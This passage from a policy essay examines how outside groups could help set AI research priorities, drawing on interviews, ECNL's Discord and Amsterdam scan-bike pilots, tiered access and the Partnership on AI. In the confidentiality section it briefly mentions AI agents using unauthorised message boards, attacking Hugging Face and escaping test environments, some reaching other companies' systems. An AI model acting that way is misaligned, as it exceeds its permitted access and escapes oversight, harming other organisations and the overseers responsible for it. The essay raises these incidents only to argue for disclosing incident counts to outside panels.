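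The interviewees mentioned 19 methods, from surveys to cooperatives, but companies used few of them and mostly just consulted people. They tended to do this late, to get quick comments on an existing product or research decision. In several cases they consulted specialists in law, education or health instead of the public. One practitioner said these specialists usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that what they work on becomes the company's intellectual property. A representative organisation could hardly accept those terms.

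Participation costs money and takes time, and product teams work to tight deadlines. The people who want it often work apart from the teams that would have to use the results, and it can be unclear who is responsible for it. Some practitioners also worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One described how bad it looks when a company releases something that hurts a community and then asks that community to help fix it. Companies have little reason to publish their attempts, because critics may attack them more harshly for a flawed project than for doing nothing, so other companies have few examples to learn from.

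Several interviewees thought participation was harder for general-purpose models than for products with a clear use. People can discuss a particular medical device, but it is difficult to ask them about a model that might do almost anything. This obstacle matters less for setting research priorities, because a helpline charity, for example, does not need to understand every use of a chatbot to argue that someone should study emotional dependence on it.

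The sample is small and consists largely of people who favour participation, so they may exaggerate how much their employers obstruct it. They had less reason to understate how much participation was taking place, so their reports that companies did little of it are more convincing. The interviews covered products as well as research, and they took place before OpenAI and Anthropic began their exercises later in 2023.

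One practitioner would have spent more time on public engagement, but already knew that the company's language model had to become more truthful. This is a fair reason, though not really an obstacle. Outsiders add least when everyone agrees on the most urgent problem, and more when a laboratory has to choose between its fifth and fifteenth priorities.

### Two pilots of early involvement

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on human rights and civic freedoms, has tried to involve people before a system exists. It developed a procedure with the consultancy Society Inside and tested it on two projects. The procedure requires a purpose that goes beyond the developer's interests, a fair process, and visible effects on the result.

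The first partner was Discord, a social media platform whose safety team was planning models to detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes sessions with digital rights experts in Amsterdam and Lisbon, a technical meeting at Discord's head office, an online consultation with young people, and a final session in Taipei. These ran from June 2024 to February 2025. ECNL dealt with engineers, lawyers and product staff as well as the public policy team, and found that this made discussions of technical limits franker.

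The drawback of joining early was that Discord had less concrete information to share about products it had not yet designed. ECNL could make recommendations but not decisions. It reports that its input could influence several product areas, but gives no example of a changed model. In the table's terms, it advised on naming topics and on design.

The second pilot concerned "scan bikes", which the City of Amsterdam was developing to photograph public spaces and analyse the images with AI. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) reports that the city surveyed 862 residents, then held a focus group of about 40 and chose a panel of 15 that included both supporters and critics of AI. The panel helped with the design over several sessions. The city budgeted €30,000 for the whole process, and its contract terms required the AI supplier to help residents contribute.

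Amsterdam changed how long it kept data, what the vehicle looked like, and when, where and how often it scanned. The project team recorded how comments had affected the design and explained why it could not accept some of them. Focus group members had also asked whether the city should build the scanner at all. The team let them discuss this and explore less intrusive options, but the project went ahead.

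Fifteen people can improve the bike's design, but some of the people it photographs may still not see it as legitimate. The City of Amsterdam reports that when researchers observed people's reactions to the bike in the street in July 2024, many did not fully understand what it was for.

The two pilots do not establish that early involvement makes a system more likely to reflect people's values, although ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* says they confirmed it. Neither pilot compared early involvement with late involvement, and ECNL was assessing its own procedure. The Amsterdam changes do show that residents can alter a technical design when someone has to answer their comments. However, neither project was frontier AI research, and a city, unlike a laboratory, has elected leaders who may lose votes over surveillance.

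### Which constraints apply at which stage

The four constraints do not apply equally throughout a research project. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases.

| Constraint | Naming topics | Ranking them | Designing a study | Carrying it out | Publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Security | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
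| Commercial interest | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Public funding rules | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |

Confidentiality and security constraints are strongest at the later stages, but technical nonprofits have gained access there. These constraints therefore poorly explain why outsiders have so little say in ranking research priorities. Commercial interest and the rules on public money are more likely reasons.

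### Confidentiality and risks that outsiders have not heard about

One way to work around confidentiality is to rank questions in public and then design the studies in private. In British medicine, the James Lind Alliance follows roughly this order, leaving the detailed research questions until after the top ten priorities are chosen. An AI laboratory could likewise accept a publicly chosen question, such as whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

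The objection is that people cannot rank a risk nobody has told them about. How serious this is depends on where the harm happens. If the public is harmed, outsiders may notice first, as Reddit users did with emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Workers likewise know when their employer starts to monitor them.

Harm that begins inside a laboratory is different because outsiders may not know about it. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May 2026, but the public heard nothing about the agents' attack on Hugging Face until July. A panel of outsiders meeting in June could have put interactions between AI systems on its list of research priorities, since Delaney and colleagues had identified this research gap in 2024, but it could not have known how urgent the subject had become.

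The panel could have learned that it had misjudged a problem without seeing many of the laboratory's secrets. Suppose its members believe that agents escape from their test environments about once a year, and rank the problem eighth. The laboratory's records show 40 escapes in six months, four of which reached another company's systems. Those two numbers would probably move the problem to the top of the list. The panel would not need to know how the agents escaped, which is the information that could help an attacker.

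Ranking research priorities usually takes little secret information when the harm occurs in public, but usually more when it occurs inside a laboratory. In the laboratory case, the company would have to disclose at least the number and seriousness of incidents, and it might refuse or count them in a way that makes it look better.

Unions, patient groups and technical nonprofits might jointly nominate two or three vetted representatives, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and check the panel's ranking against the laboratory's incident summaries. They would then tell the panel which questions should move up or down, without giving the confidential reasons.

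The agreement would have to be narrower than the ones Groves's interviewee described. The company should not own the representatives' work, and the representatives should be free to say publicly that the company had refused to show them something. The other panel members would still have to trust a judgement they could not examine. The representatives might also become insiders, as some AIDS activists did, so they should probably serve for only a year or two.

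### Security and tiered access

Security matters mainly once outsiders help to design or run tests, because a research priority such as "study whether models help people make pathogens" contains no information that would help someone make a pathogen.

As a remedy, laboratories have tried tiered access, in which different organisations see different amounts. Anthropic's three tiers, for example, let METR read far more than SecureBio. This is sensible, because a reviewer of one biological test does not need the company's internal messages. But Anthropic also ties the right to publish freely to the higher tiers, and an organisation's freedom to criticise what it has seen need not depend on how much it can safely see.

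Anthropic could also publish its criteria for the tiers and have an outside body apply them, a role European regulators play for social media data. An organisation that did not qualify could then at least learn whether it was rejected because of its security or its opinions.

Secure facilities, which Casper and Mindermann also want, would help organisations that cannot afford a confidentiality system like METR's. In one, a counsellor from the helpline charity could read conversations that users had agreed to share and help decide which showed dependence, without taking records away. The laboratory would have to pay for the staff and the room, and the charity would have to spare the counsellor.

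A laboratory might reply that representative organisations lack the knowledge to use such access. For the student report *Beyond Code*, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six civil society participants in the making of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. They concluded that both the technical subject matter and poor procedures for participation held these organisations back. Six interviews cannot settle the question, but laboratories can fix poor procedures much faster than charities can train engineers.

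### Commercial interest and pooled money

As Meta's election study illustrates, a company can let outsiders control a study's methods and still protect itself by limiting which studies happen.

Funding from several sources helps outsiders stay independent and can stop a company from buying their agreement, but it cannot make the company act on their advice. The James Lind Alliance allows several partners to share the cost of a priority-setting partnership. In ECNL's work with Discord, two foundations paid for ECNL's time, while Discord covered costs such as travel, venues and payments to participants. ECNL still described an imbalance, because it relied on Discord's resources and on Discord to carry out its advice.

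Medical partnerships exclude drug companies, but excluding laboratories in the same way would be impractical. Laboratories could instead advise without voting, as researchers who do not treat patients do in those partnerships. A laboratory's staff could explain which questions their records might answer, what a study would cost and which questions they had already investigated. People with no commercial interest would then rank the questions.

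The laboratory could still ignore the list, so a written duty to respond matters. The duty might give it 90 days to state which of the ten questions it would study, which it would let outsiders study, and why it had rejected the rest. Amsterdam did this on a small scale when it explained why it had rejected residents' suggestions.

A laboratory could meet such a duty with bland statements about its commitment to safety, but this would be harder if several laboratories had to answer the same list. If four agreed to study emotional dependence and the fifth called it infeasible, journalists and regulators would know to question the fifth. If all five refused, the public would at least have evidence that the laboratories shared an interest in not studying it. Laboratories might accept the duty because it does not force them to do the research, which makes it much weaker than a vote.

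### Public money and who may decide where it goes

Officials usually cannot let an outside group award public money. In British medicine, this is not a problem because the people who rank research questions do not award the grants. A charity can help rank a question and later compete for money to study it, as long as it has no part in awarding the grant.

This satisfies the rules on conflicts of interest, but no one has to act on the list. A government AI institute could add a written duty to respond to the list without giving up its legal responsibility. It could also reserve part of a grant programme for the highest-ranked questions within its remit. Ministers would still set that remit, so the British institute would not act on a list headed by discrimination under its current one.

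Once the work begins, payment in arrears and low reimbursement rates favour organisations with reserves. Public bodies could fix much of this by paying small organisations in advance and covering their full costs.

Rules on public spending can also help. Amsterdam was able to require its supplier to cooperate with residents because it was buying the system. Groves suggests that governments could set a minimum level of public participation for the AI they buy. A health service could go further and require a supplier to study a question that patients had ranked highly, such as how often a transcription tool invents remarks. A laboratory that wanted the contract would then have a commercial reason to do the research. But this approach covers only products that governments buy, and does little for questions about models a company uses internally.

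### Whether participation is only for show

Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that benefit the host's reputation and little else. One of Groves's experts on participation recalled meetings where those in charge treated the expert's presence as approval.

The digital rights organisation Access Now made a similar complaint when it left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. Technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016. By the time Access Now left, more than half of the Partnership's roughly 100 members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020).

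Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership moving towards one.

The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time, and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how some companies handled these problems, but declined to name the companies. The Partnership had taken no position on facial recognition because it chose its subjects case by case, according to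 where it could have the most effect.

The disagreement over facial recognition is weak evidence that the Partnership on AI was a sham. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while other members, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, supported bans. Because the Partnership sought consensus among its members, it was unlikely to call for a ban. It could still criticise some uses of AI, and had opposed using algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial.

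The complaint that companies did not respond to civil society is more convincing. Joining a contest does not show that a company changed a decision because a rights group asked. Lyons may have had better examples, but nobody could check them without the companies' names. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Access Now may have expected too much from one year, but by keeping these details secret, the Partnership withheld the evidence that might have proved the complaint wrong.

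Civil society groups can hold most of the seats and still have little influence, so a better measure is whether participants can point to a decision that changed or to a written refusal with reasons. Participants in the Amsterdam case can, as can those in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, though only for one principle about disability. Members of OpenAI's commission can point to grants, but not to a public explanation of what happened to the commission's other proposals. Participants in Anthropic's 2026 dialogues can point to one loosely described experiment.

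An outside organisation can apply part of this test before it joins, by checking whether the company has promised an answer.

### Whether shared ranking can keep up

A medical priority-setting partnership typically takes 12 to 18 months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on an index of AI capability from the research organisation Epoch AI had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leading model now stays first for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven to eleven times during one partnership.

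The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new leading model does not make every old question obsolete. Some new leaders were only slightly better than the models they replaced. A question about a particular training method may be out of date within months, but the question of whether chatbots increase loneliness is as open as it was several models ago. Patients' questions last partly because they concern problems in people's lives, and a panel on AI could word its questions around such problems too.

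The research can also take longer than the ranking. Meta's election study took more than three years to produce its first papers, so spending six months choosing the questions would have added relatively little time. Six months would be far too long for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

The Nuffield Trust describes a project in which researchers adapted and shortened the medical method to choose which innovations in adult social care to evaluate. The team reduced a longlist of 158 innovations to 25 and then to five within four months. Starting from a list of existing innovations probably saved much of the time that a partnership spends collecting and sorting people's questions. It also gave more power to whoever compiled the list.

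A standing panel could be even faster, because organisers would not have to recruit and brief members for each round. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an evidence centre in Wales collected 223 questions from 44 groups in three rounds over 18 months. After each round, it usually took one to three months to add questions to its research programme, though it dealt with some urgent ones in a week. The centre did the research itself and had close links with the Welsh government, so it did not have to persuade a separate funder. It may have missed groups that nobody in its network knew.

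A panel on frontier AI could rank its questions every three months and hold an extra meeting after a serious incident. Laboratories could carry on with their existing work in the meantime. Amsterdam's engineers kept working during the consultation, but it still added months to the project, and some people felt it was slowing development down.

As the panel's members learned the vocabulary and got to know the laboratories' staff, they would work faster, but they could also become distant from the people they represented. Regular turnover would limit this problem. If a panel had 24 members and replaced three every quarter, nobody would serve for more than two years, and most members would always have enough experience to help the newcomers. An annual open survey could bring in questions from people the panel had overlooked, including those whose organisations could not spare anyone to join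 it.
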